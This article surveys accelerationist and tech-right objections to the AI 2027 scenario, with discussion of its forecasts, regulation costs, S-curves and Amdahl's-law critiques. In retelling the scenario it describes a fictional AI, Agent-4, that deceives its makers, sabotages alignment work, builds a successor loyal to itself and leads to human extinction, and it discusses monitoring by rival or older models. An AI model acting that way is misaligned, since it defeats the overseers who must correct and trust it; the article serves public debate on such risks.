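# Accelerationist and tech-right rebuttals to the AI 2027 scenario, April to May 2025

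## What AI 2027 forecast and who objected

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario in which artificial intelligence takes over AI research during 2027 and far surpasses people at every mental task by the end of that year. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published it online on 3 April 2025 through the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that Kokotajlo leads. The scenario has two endings, one in which the leading AI company keeps racing and humanity dies, and another in which the company slows down briefly and people stay in control. Accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, called the scenario fearmongering meant to promote regulation. Other critics, mostly from outside that camp, criticized the models used to forecast its dates.

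Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024. According to the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement on leaving, which put millions of dollars of equity at risk. More than a year before ChatGPT came out, his shorter 2021 forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, anticipated sweeping controls on chip exports and $100 million training runs. Lifland has a strong record in forecasting competitions, Larsen founded an AI policy group, and Dean was a Harvard student working on AI hardware. Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, turned their drafts into readable prose.

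### The story

AI 2027 opens in mid-2025 with clumsy AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The leading company, the fictional OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of its competitors and concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. By early 2026 its model Agent-1 speeds up algorithmic progress (improvements in training methods) by 50%. Agent-2 triples the pace in January 2027.

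In February 2027 China steals Agent-2's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The theft narrows the American lead and gives both governments a reason to hurry. By March OpenBrain has Agent-3, a superhuman coder that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which AI 2027 equates to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. This only quadruples the rate of algorithmic progress, because other parts of research become the bottleneck. The speedup reaches tenfold in June and about fiftyfold in September, when Agent-4 arrives and a single copy does AI research better than any human.

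Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that it has not adopted the goals its makers specified. They trained it to succeed at hard tasks, but could distinguish honesty from the appearance of honesty only where someone could check the answer. Researchers notice that Agent-4 seems to be sabotaging alignment work, and in October a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. With China two months behind, a committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using the model, and the scenario branches at that decision.

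In the race ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 rather than the company, and Agent-5 wins officials' trust largely by giving them very good advice. The Chinese system is misaligned too. After an arms build-up, the two AIs negotiate a peace treaty that puts a joint successor in charge of everything. In mid-2030, that successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories.

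In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down instead. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, brings in several dozen outside researchers, catches the model in contradictory lies and shuts it down. Its replacement is weaker but reasons in English that people can read. Meanwhile, the president uses the Defense Production Act to close the AI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. According to AI 2027's own short summary, the outcome is a superintelligence that obeys the committee, which happens to use its power fairly well, and a deal with China's weaker, still misaligned AI.

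The two endings of AI 2027 help explain why it annoyed people who favour fast, lightly regulated technology. In the race ending, the officials who bring on the catastrophe argue that a pause would hand the lead to China. In the other ending, the rescue involves a federal takeover of most of the industry. The authors write that the scenario "is not a recommendation or exhortation" and that they reject many of the choices in both endings, though they say that slowing down was the better vote.

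They wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, Lifland said the team had tried for a while to write a good outcome that did not depend on solving alignment within a two- or three-month slowdown, but could not come up with a realistic one. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) who shares the team's fears, called the slowdown ending an exercise in hope in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*.

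### Where the year 2027 came from

*AI 2027* was developed mostly by writing and rewriting a story. According to its statement of purpose, the authors repeatedly asked what would happen next, wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, and then scrapped the draft and started over. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of companies and governments, and took comments from more than 100 people. Lifland acknowledges that with so much detail, any specific claim in the story is unlikely taken alone. He recalls giving the particular goals that the AIs end up with a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

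The story comes with five research supplements, on computing power, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security. The timelines forecast estimates when a superhuman coder will arrive, and the takeoff forecast estimates how long it will take to get from there to superintelligence. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander complained that many readers had missed the supplements, which he thought turned a "cool story" into a contribution backed by research.

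Lifland described a more modest role for the forecasts. The computing forecast was ready early, and the team put it more or less directly into the plot. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came late, when moving the key events to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting, so the team made few changes. The takeoff forecast helped the team space out the milestones. Otherwise, he told AXRP, the two documents mainly explained the team's reasoning.

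The date came from Kokotajlo's judgement in 2024, when the team began writing. Lifland reports that Kokotajlo thought AI systems were already very good at most things except long tasks, which require noticing mistakes, correcting them and changing approach. He thought developers had not yet trained heavily for that skill, and that a few more orders of magnitude of such training might be enough. He also could not find a benchmark on which AI would still fall short of the top score after 2027 if the trend continued. Data on the length of tasks that AI can complete came later and became the main basis of the published model.

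The 2027 date began as a hunch, so refuting the timelines model does not refute the date's original basis. But AI 2027 also cannot present the model as the source of the date, and a hunch is much weaker support than Alexander's phrase about research suggests.

Much of the argument also depended on whether the forecast year was a mode or a median. The *mode* is the single most likely year, and the *median* is the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. These can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 6% in 2030, and spreads the remaining 49% thinly over later decades. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030 because that is when the total probability first passes 50%.

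Technology forecasts tend to run too fast because surprises cause delays more often than they speed things up. *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, a post the AI Futures Project published in the first weeks after the scenario's release, gives the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest, each with a 30% chance. None of these is likely enough to appear in a scenario that always follows the most likely next step. If they are independent, though, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Such a scenario will therefore run smoother and faster than the world probably will.

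At publication, 2027 was at or near every team member's modal year for an intelligence explosion, but nearly everyone's median was later. Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, his launch post on Astral Codex Ten, that Kokotajlo's median had slipped from 2027 to 2028 during the project. The team kept 2027 because it was still his mode and, Alexander admitted, because changing it would have been annoying. The other members' medians ranged from the later 2020s to the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies roughly a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that fast.

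AI 2027 places the arrival of the superhuman coder in March 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gave later overall medians of 2030 for Lifland and 2028 for Jurkovic, and three professional forecasters from FutureSearch came out at 2033. The ranges were very wide, with Lifland's 80% interval running from 2026 to beyond 2050. Although the scenario's starting date was earlier than these medians, the authors called its pace *within* 2027, from near-automation of research engineering to superiority at everything, roughly their median view. They allowed that it could be up to five times slower or faster.

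The claim that the authors "predicted superintelligence in 2027" is therefore slightly wrong, but they share the blame. They put the year in the title, called the scenario their "best guess", and left the qualification in what Harms described as a few tucked-away places, including a footnote. Harms wanted it to be more visible and warned in April 2025 that people would look back on the story as too fast. The authors added a plain notice near the top of the page in November 2025. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that events were moving about 70–90% as fast as the story.

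### Who read it

The AI Futures Project reported that almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, and that 166,000 watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss the scenario with Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast has a large following in the technology industry. Team members spoke at Harvard and at OpenAI. Kokotajlo appeared on the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork* and on the show of the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, so the scenario reached an audience on the American right from the start. On 15 May the *Times* columnist Ross Douthat published a long conversation with him, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat 2025).

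Vice President JD Vance then told Douthat in an interview of his own, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." The critic SE Gyges includes the exchange in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* and argues that, whatever the authors intended, audiences took the scenario as a recommendation, and as a warning about competition with China more than about unsafe AI. Vance's remark is slim evidence for a claim about audiences in general, but it suggests that a story written to show the danger of racing may have given some readers a reason to race. Vance's reading remained part of the scenario's reputation, and Axios' *First look* (2026) mentioned it again when reporting the group's later proposal to delay superintelligence to 2040.

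### The critics of the models and the plot

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, noted that the scenario had drawn a large volume of responses by July 2025. The technical responses are easy to follow today because their authors wrote at length, in public, and often got an answer. Steve Newman argued that research as a whole cannot speed up several hundredfold if even one part of it stays slow. Peter Johnson found that the timelines model gave an early date almost regardless of its starting point. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* raises the difficulty of dividing a project among many agents and fitting the pieces back together. One objection in *Comments on AI 2027* is that forecasters who list the gaps between a benchmark and real work keep discovering new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. One of the scenario's authors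 replies there that the worry deserves some weight. Diego Basch, a sceptic, bet the team $100 at even odds that no superhuman coder would exist by the end of 2028.

Some of these critics disputed the scenario's events rather than its numbers. Harms thought it was a mistake to give OpenBrain a clear lead, because the real companies are close together, researchers move between them, and people talk at parties. He also doubted that China would see itself as falling behind. The team answered that most industries have a leader, and that once AI speeds up research enough, even a lead of a few months becomes a wide gap in ability. The second argument assumes the fast takeoff that many of the critics disputed.

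Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to debates on AI risk, asked why Agent-4 does nothing when the humans catch it, given that it runs the company's cybersecurity and could read their messages. Kokotajlo agreed that this was a good objection. He suggested that Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but poor at office politics, or that the committee might make its decision where Agent-4 can't see it. He added that readers who found neither explanation convincing could take the objection as a reason to doubt the slowdown ending. That would leave the grimmer ending, which shows that some of the scenario's sharpest readers were far from thinking it alarmist.

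### The accelerationists and the tech right

Effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc, is a movement that developed on Twitter from about 2022. Its supporters hold that people should develop AI and other technology as fast as they can, with little regulation. The tech right is a looser term for investors, founders, writers and officials who combine right-of-centre politics with enthusiasm for fast, lightly regulated technology. The two groups overlap, and many people in the technology industry belong to neither.

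Both had quarrelled with AI safety advocates well before April 2025, often calling them "doomers", a mostly hostile word for people who think AI may well cause human extinction. They were also winning on policy. President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety in January 2025, and in May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. AI 2027, a widely read story about AI killing everyone by 2030, came out during this dispute.

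Accelerationist and tech-right critics objected to the scenario's purpose, focusing on whom it would frighten and which laws that fear would help pass. Much of the reaction came in short posts on X, where writers can call something propaganda without saying which step of the forecast is wrong. In its survey of critics, the AI Futures Project responds to about ten people, from a YouTube host to fellow safety researchers, but presents none of them as an accelerationist or a voice of the tech right. Few accelerationist arguments therefore have a written reply from an author. The main longer critique is an essay in *City Journal*, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank.

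## The charge that AI 2027 spread fear to win regulation

Brian Chau wrote the City Journal essay. He presents it as his own in a companion post on From the New World, which The Federalist identifies as his newsletter. He once ran Alliance for the Future, a Washington nonprofit whose members, according to its *About Us* page, banded together to "oppose the escalating panic around AI". Guillaume Verdon, a founder of effective accelerationism, sits on its board. Chau had also attacked a California AI bill in Reason, under a headline describing it as "doomsday-driven".

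In the essay, Chau argues that a well-funded network of activists and nonprofits has turned fantasies about AI into a campaign for licences and limits on computing power. He calls AI 2027 the network's "latest marketing project" and points to funding from Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to AI safety causes. He says its authors present catastrophe as inevitable so that the public will accept heavy regulation. AI 2027 does not quite present it as inevitable, since people survive in one of the two endings. Its authors did find the deadly ending more plausible.

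Much of the essay is abuse. Chau compares the scenario to "confessions from a psychiatric ward" and calls its account of extinction "more grounded in severe mental illness than empirical reality". He defends this language in the companion post, writing that AI 2027 deserved "derisive tweets" more than a formal rebuttal and that he is glad such language has become acceptable, "Goldwater rule be damned". The Goldwater rule tells American psychiatrists not to diagnose public figures they haven't examined. Even a correct diagnosis would not show that the forecast is wrong. The diagnosis is also hard to reconcile with Chau's charge that AI 2027 is a marketing campaign, because deluded people believe what they say rather than choosing their words for effect.

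He also calls the scenario science fiction, and many people outside his camp agreed. The day after its release, The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) described it as "rigorously researched science fiction". The column didn't mean this as an insult, but it allowed that such stories might be better at scaring people than educating them. Later that month Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, critics of AI hype from outside the tech right, dismissed the scenario on their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, as "something that's not real". The label is a fair description of the scenario's form, but it doesn't settle how likely the events are.

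### What regulation would cost

Chau conflates three claims: that the forecast is false, that its authors want regulation, and that regulation would do harm. Wanting regulation does not make a forecast false. A company that sells flood insurance wants people to worry about floods, but it may still be right about the risk. A correct forecast can also lead to harmful regulation.

Most of the essay's numbers concern the harm. Chau cites Will Rinehart, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, who puts the cost of complying with existing AI regulation between $4 billion and $177 billion. Chau says that current laws in California and Europe govern technology and data rather than AI specifically, and that the estimate leaves out the stricter measures AI safety groups propose. That omission and the width of the range make the estimate a poor guide to what those measures would cost.

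The most striking number is the compliance work for a single reporting rule, up to 1,140 hours per business. That is a little over half a year's work for one full-time employee, or $114,000 at $100 an hour. Chau then supposes dozens of such rules and tens of thousands of companies. At the same hourly rate, two dozen rules and 10,000 companies would come to about $27 billion, so his claim that the costs would reach billions follows from his assumptions.

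But the assumptions do not fit the rule, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in 2024 for companies that train the largest models or run the largest computing clusters. There are few such companies, and half a year of one employee's time is a tiny part of their spending. The proposal also carried out part of Biden's AI order, which Trump had revoked before AI 2027 appeared. Chau's stronger argument is that fixed costs weigh more on a start-up than on an established company, so badly drawn rules can protect incumbents.

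He treats the fate of SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models, as a sign that both parties are losing patience with the alarm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and Democrats on the House science committee had criticized its proposals as "without a sound evidentiary basis". But Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, six months before AI 2027 was published. One of his objections was that it covered only the largest models when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, which suggests he didn't think the danger was imaginary. His veto was also a decision about one bill, and it isn't evidence about when superintelligence will arrive.

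Whether regulation costs too much depends on how large the danger is and whether the rules would reduce it. Even $4 billion may be a waste if superintelligence is decades away or harmless, but $177 billion is cheap if AI has a few percent chance of killing everyone within a decade and a law would noticeably cut that chance. The argument about harm therefore depends on the forecast being wrong, but cannot show that it is. To argue that the forecast is wrong, Chau relies on the S-curve, the idea that research fields advance quickly at first and then meet diminishing returns.

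### What the authors wanted

Chau was largely right about what the authors wanted. In their spring 2025 survey of reactions to *AI 2027*, they said they might start on policy recommendations, whose broad outlines "shouldn't be too surprising" to anyone who had heard their podcasts.

The recommendations arrived in July 2026. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* reported that six authors, including Kokotajlo and Larsen, wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040. Under their plan, the United States and China would agree to a slowdown that each could verify. Companies would disclose "everything but the model weights", in Kokotajlo's phrase, so that outsiders could check their work. Power would be spread across more companies and countries. Larsen said development should take perhaps a decade instead of one year. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast interview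 with Kokotajlo about the plan, note that even on this slower path, only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander writes that this proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, "isn't another prediction" but a wish list. He also says that it starts from a timeline similar to AI 2027's, on course for disaster, and then gives America more foresight. The forecast thus supplies the reason for the policy, much as Chau suspected.

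AI 2027 says that its goal is predictive accuracy. A footnote mentions people who mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of a self-fulfilling prophecy, and adds, "We emphatically are not doing this". That denial covers predictions meant to bring about what they describe, such as talking up a race in order to start one. Chau instead accuses the team of describing a disaster so that people will act to prevent it. The team would be unlikely to deny hoping for that. Lifland told AXRP that they wanted to reach a wide audience, and that the danger "feels more pressing or real" in a scenario than in an abstract argument.

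A climate researcher made a gentler version of the complaint to Kokotajlo online. The researcher said that scenarios like this one can harm readers' mental health, so outside experts, including sceptics, should vouch for their rigour before release. Kokotajlo sympathized but said his first priority was working out what the future might look like and communicating it clearly. He doubted that sceptics' approval would calm anyone, since it would make the scenario harder to dismiss. He hoped that including the slowdown ending had helped.

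None of this shows that the authors bent the forecast. People who believe AI may kill everyone will naturally want to slow it down, so the authors' belief could easily have come before their policy goals. It would be more telling if the scenario departed from what they believed in a way that helped those goals. The date does, since by publication it was a year earlier than Kokotajlo's median. The gap was small, but it made the story more alarming.

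Other evidence suggests that AI 2027 was not propaganda. A story written to promote regulation would presumably show regulation working well, but in AI 2027's better ending people survive partly by luck. Lifland accepted that description on AXRP, and Max Harms, in his commentary for MIRI, found "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" in that ending. The authors also took bets from sceptics and promised thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. Kokotajlo took a financial risk in leaving OpenAI, which also suggests that he believes what he says.

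Chau also had a policy interest, having led an organization formed to oppose panic about AI. If such an interest were enough to discredit a forecast, it would discredit his prediction of slowing progress too.

### The endings as a policy

*LessDoom*, a blog post Sergey wrote the day after AI 2027 appeared, accepted the scenario's timelines but objected to its politics. He thought human-level AI within a couple of years was very plausible, with superhuman AI shortly after. His objection was that the scenario offers two paths, one to abundance and democracy and the other to everyone's death, and that most readers would ignore the disclaimers and take the first as a serious policy endorsement.

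Lifland gave AXRP several reasons for writing two endings. The team wanted to imagine success and see which decisions separated it from failure. It also worried that a single ending would make the authors look more confident of doom than they were, and thought two would appeal to a wider range of readers.

These are sensible reasons, but they concern what the team intended, and Sergey was writing about how people would read the result. He had a point, since the team does think slowing down was the better vote. But their later proposal, Plan A, suggests the slowdown ending was never their plan. That ending concentrates computing power in OpenBrain and gets through the dangerous part within months, whereas Plan A spreads power out and takes more than a decade.

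Sergey's second objection was to how the AIs take over. He listed four assumptions: that all the AIs are identical, that they share a memory people cannot read, that the newest ones all work on a single problem, and that nobody else has an AI as good. He expected more variety, since companies already give copies of a model different instructions and train some models for code and others for creative writing. He thought that many of the hundreds of thousands of agents would be assigned to look for and report deception, and that a shared memory would then expose a plot to the humans. He also counted four leading American labs at roughly the same level. With one Chinese lab added, a rogue AI would have to hide from four rivals or persuade them to help.

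The protection this offers depends on how different the AIs are. Copies of one model share weights whatever instructions they receive, so they may share hidden goals. Sergey expected the authors to reply that their AI would ignore its instructions, and he answered that this depends on how the company trains it. Separately trained models are a better safeguard. AI 2027 already includes a little of this, since the older Agent-3 helps monitor Agent-4, but Agent-3 is the weaker model.

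On AXRP, host Daniel Filan asked Lifland whether the future would hold one AI or many, and Lifland said he had no strong view. He thought that if rival companies had trustworthy AIs, much would depend on whether those AIs could show that another company's AI was untrustworthy. If they could not, the rogue AI might take over its own company first and bargain with the others later. He added that in a fast takeoff a few people or governments might make one decisive choice about the future, and the number of AIs would then matter less.

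That last reply depends on fast AI progress, as did the team's earlier defence of giving OpenBrain a clear lead. Lifland's median for the time from automated coding to superintelligence is two years, but he sees a roughly one-in-five chance that it takes more than ten. Over ten years, rival AIs would have far more time to catch one another misbehaving.

### If America slows down

Sergey wrote that the main drawback of an American slowdown is that it makes a Chinese victory much more likely, an outcome neither ending shows. He told the authors to write that scenario if they were serious about the United States slowing down alone.

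He is right about the omission, but AI 2027 does consider China, and fear of losing the lead dominates the committee's debate. The scenario also gives a reason to expect an American lead, since in it China holds only about 12% of the world's AI computing power and makes chips about three years behind the best. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained thought the team was underestimating China's chances of catching up or overtaking. The team acknowledged that many people shared his doubts and promised a longer defence.

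One reader replied to Sergey's post that slowing down may let a rival slow down too, and that the two countries could sign a treaty. The reader added that Chinese leaders may not want a race, since Xi Jinping had spoken about the risk of extinction from AI and, as far as the reader knew, no top American politician had. The reader also argued that if nobody can control the AI, it will kill everyone whichever country builds it.

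The disagreement is about how likely a hurried project is to produce an AI that obeys its makers. If success is likely, the main danger is the ending Sergey said was missing, since finishing second could mean living under someone else's superintelligence. Finishing first gains nothing if the AI is unlikely to obey. AI 2027 argues that a hurried project would probably fail. Sergey had more faith in AIs checking one another, and he worried less about that failure than about losing the race.

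JD Vance raised the same difficulty in an interview with Ross Douthat, which RealClearReligion (2025) listed on 21 May 2025, six days after Douthat's conversation with Kokotajlo appeared. After Vance said he had read Kokotajlo's paper, Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. China might not pause as well, he said, and Americans might then find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Unlike Chau, who thought the whole subject belonged in a psychiatric ward, Vance treated a pause as an open question with a serious objection to it.

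### A divided right

Others on the right were also curious. Kokotajlo reported that Dean Ball, a policy writer who went on to advise the Trump White House on AI, had read a draft and liked it. He described Ball as "more in the e/acc camp" and said that, at least until recently, Ball had expected advanced AI to arrive later than Kokotajlo did. This is only Kokotajlo's account, and Ball may have liked the draft without believing it. Glenn Beck also interviewed Kokotajlo, which shows only that Beck thought his audience should hear the argument. Still, these reactions are hard to reconcile with the idea that the right saw AI 2027 simply as propaganda for regulation.

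David Sacks, an investor who was then President Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, held a view closer to Chau's. "The Doomer narratives were wrong," he wrote on X on 9 August 2025, in a post that Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted with approval. He said that doomers had expected one leading model to improve itself rapidly and leave the others far behind, but that the leading models were clustering around similar scores and companies kept overtaking one another.

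The post does not mention AI 2027, and neither do the contemporary reports, Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* and Lichtenberg's (2025) *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*. The description fits OpenBrain well enough, but it also fits years of earlier writing about AI risk, so it would be a mistake to present the post as a reply to the scenario.

August 2025 was too early to test AI 2027, because the story's takeoff comes in 2027 and OpenBrain's lead is short until then. In the scenario, several public models, one with downloadable weights, match or beat OpenBrain's older Agent-0 in early 2026, so one would expect a crowded field in August 2025. Sacks himself cautioned that the race was "highly dynamic" and that the balance might not last.

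He also wrote that models "must be heavily prompted" and that people must check their output repeatedly. Those claims have held up less well. Alexander credits AI 2027 with predicting the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026.

Sacks and the authors were closer on concentrated power than their language suggests. Sacks thought the most likely AI dystopia was a combination of corporate and state power, with a single entity in control. AI 2027's *better* ending describes something very similar, and the authors' 2040 proposal tries to avoid it by spreading power among companies and countries. But Sacks trusted competition to keep power dispersed, while the authors want governments to slow that competition down.

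The administration's advisers kept up the argument. Late in 2025, Sriram Krishnan complained that "timelines keep expanding", a remark Transformer included in *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025*. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported Sacks's warning that pessimism could make America lose the AI race. By July, Axios was describing the administration as having just come around to AI safety, though Axios still expected the 2040 plan to struggle in Washington. The older suspicion persisted on the right. In September, *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID Rolled Up Into One Package* (Strom, 2026), published on the conservative site HotAir, argued that panic about AI was once again pushing regulation that benefits elites and not the public.

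## The argument that AI research will slow down

Brian Chau's one empirical argument against AI 2027, made in City Journal, is that every major research field has eventually followed an S-curve. He cites physics, chemistry, economics, antibiotics, railroads and computer processors. Chau thinks progress in AI may already be flattening, because the remaining problems are getting harder faster than researchers' tools are improving.

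The usual S-curve is the logistic curve. A quantity N on this curve grows at the rate rN(1 − N/K), where K is the ceiling and r sets the initial pace. When N is small compared with K, 1 − N/K is close to 1 and growth looks exponential, with a doubling time of about 0.69/r. The curve is steepest when N reaches half the ceiling, then flattens.

Knowing that growth has a ceiling isn't enough to predict when it will slow. At 1% of its ceiling, a logistic process still grows at 99% of its initial percentage rate, so it is almost indistinguishable from an exponential one. It reaches half the ceiling after log₂ 99, or about 6.6, of its initial doubling times. That takes a little over three years if the doubling time is six months, and thirteen years if it is two years. Chau doesn't estimate the ceiling, so his argument is consistent with a slowdown next year or decades from now. Transistor counts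 in processors, one of his own examples, doubled about every two years for roughly half a century.

Chau also quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks the computing power needed for different tasks follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Because computing power grows exponentially, it moves along that scale at a steady pace. If Hanson is right, AI will master more new tasks each year until it has mastered half of them, and fewer each year after that. But this too gives no date for the slowdown unless someone knows where the middle of the curve is. In his companion post on From the New World, Chau says he was glad of the chance to teach people about "diffusion curves". Those curves usually describe how a product spreads, and their ceiling is the number of possible users, but nobody knows the equivalent number for AI research.

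Chau mentions "preliminary evidence" that progress was "gradually slowing down" but doesn't present it. Later tests of public models by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, went against him. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported the results and added that the progress was getting harder to measure.

### The speed-ups in the takeoff forecast

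Chau says AI 2027 assumes that progress will keep compounding at a fixed or faster rate, but the scenario's *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) assumes that research gets much harder. It first estimates how long people would need to get from each stage to the next without AI help and with a fixed supply of computing power. It then estimates how much AI would speed up the work. A speed-up of 5 means that one week with AI brings as much algorithmic progress as five weeks without it.

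| Stage | What the AI can do | Speed-up | Time to next stage, people only | Time to next stage, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best engineer's coding, faster and cheaper, while people still choose most experiments | 5 | 4 years | about 4 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The best researcher's whole job, faster and cheaper | 25 | 19 years | about 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best person | 250 | 95 years | about 2 months |
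| Artificial superintelligence | Every mental task, much better than the best person | 2,000 | | |

Each step is about five times harder than the last, but the speed-ups more than compensate. Nineteen years of human work would take nine months at 25 times the normal pace and one month at 250 times, and the forecast of four months falls between the two. The median time from superhuman coder to superintelligence is about a year, longer than the sum of the steps because each estimate has a long tail of slow outcomes. For the last step, the 80% interval for the time humans alone would need runs from 2.4 years to a million years, so the forecast does allow for a stall.

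Their model also expresses diminishing returns as a number, r, which is how many times AI research ability doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. Once AIs do the research, greater ability also means more effort per month, so each doubling of ability comes sooner than the last if r is above 1, and later if r is below 1. Kokotajlo and Lifland's central figures imply an r of about 4. Tom Davidson, whose earlier takeoff model they drew on, put r at 2 in 2022 and later lowered it to 1.2. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for the research group Epoch AI, thought r was probably near or below 1 after accounting for the need for experiments and data. They expected AI to make its own software less than ten times more efficient before the process fizzled.

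This is a better version of Chau's objection because it includes the conditions needed for progress to slow. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the lower estimates mostly measure how much less compute new algorithms need to match old results, and so miss abilities that old algorithms could not have reached with any amount of compute. That is a fair point, but they admit that such gains are hard to measure, and an r of 4 rests largely on their intuition.

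The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* agrees that the speed-ups in AI research must level off somewhere. It finds no sign that the best human researchers are near the limit, since they are so far ahead of the average. It also finds no reason to put the limit on how much an AI can learn from a given amount of data at the human level. There is no particular reason to put that limit a thousand times higher either.

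### Newman and the slowest step

Steve Newman, a software engineer, praised the forecast as thorough but disputed how much it expects AI to speed up research. In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), he noted that the forecast's estimates of how long the work would take humans without AI add up to well over a century. Doing that work in a few years would require AI to accelerate nearly every detail of it.

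Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, if AI can make a share p of the work go s times faster, the whole job goes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. However large s becomes, the total speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − p). If AI can't accelerate 5% of the work, the limit is 20 times. A 250-fold speed-up requires that share to be below 0.4%, or less than ten minutes of a forty-hour week. A 2,000-fold speed-up requires it to be below 0.05%, or little more than one minute.

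Newman called a 2,000-fold speed-up in AI research "pricing to perfection". He thought the research involved too many kinds of work, such as cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety, and that some would be harder to automate than others. When a reader asked whether the Amdahl's Law argument could "work in the opposite direction", he imagined an AI that was vastly better than people at 150 research activities, moderately better at 40 and little help with the last 10. If those 10 made up just 1% of the work, progress could be at most 100 times faster.

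Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated the objection, arguing that an AI that chooses better experiments needs fewer of them, which leaves less work that it can't speed up. Newman partly agreed, but he doubted that choosing experiments well could make up for every bottleneck. He also expected AIs to develop this skill late.

*AI 2027*'s survey of its critics favored a reply by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Greenblatt asked Newman to imagine a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all thinking 1,000 times faster than normal. He expected pure mathematics to advance more than 1,000 times faster, even though it too involves many different tasks, because the copies could do all of them. Similarly, a superhuman AI researcher is by definition better than the best people at every part of the job. It leaves no tasks that only humans can do, so the bottleneck described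 by Amdahl's law does not arise. Greenblatt conceded that the objection is partly valid at the earlier stage, when the AI is superhuman only at coding.

In *Updates from comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), Newman said he had misread the milestones and withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each one. Greenblatt's objection succeeded partly because of how he defined a superhuman AI researcher, which he thought would probably have to match the best experts at nearly everything except vision. Such a system is harder to build than the one Newman had in mind, and people would have to build it without its help. Tasks that are hard to automate may therefore delay the milestone, even though they cannot slow research after it. Newman said he might lengthen his own estimates for that reason.

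### Experiments and computing power

Greenblatt told Newman that a good argument about bottlenecks would have to be about computing power. Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* makes that argument. It predicts excellent coding agents soon, but does not accept that they would make research five times faster.

Ideas that work in small AI models often fail in large ones. According to one of the reviewer's sources, companies test a change at ten or twelve sizes before using it in a major training run, and each test can take days or weeks. Faster coders don't make the chips run these tests any faster. The reviewer estimated the gain from superhuman coders at between 20% and a factor of three.

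Kokotajlo and Lifland also expected bottlenecks. They guessed that coding would go about 100 times faster but research only five times faster. Most of the research speedup would come from companies concentrating their chips on the best project, running smaller experiments and wasting fewer runs on bugs. The reviewer asked why companies hadn't already hired people to make these improvements if they were so valuable. One answer is that some of the work is useful only if done within minutes, which the reviewer accepted for some kinds of labour.

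The reviewer then asks readers to choose between a laboratory with 200,000 automated coders and 5 million H100s (standard AI chips) for experiments, and one with 33,300 coders and 6 million H100s. The reviewer would bet on the second, and I think most readers would find that reasonable.

But both laboratories already have superhuman coders, so the choice shows only that extra coders are worth less than extra chips. It is weak evidence of how much the first 33,300 coders would add.

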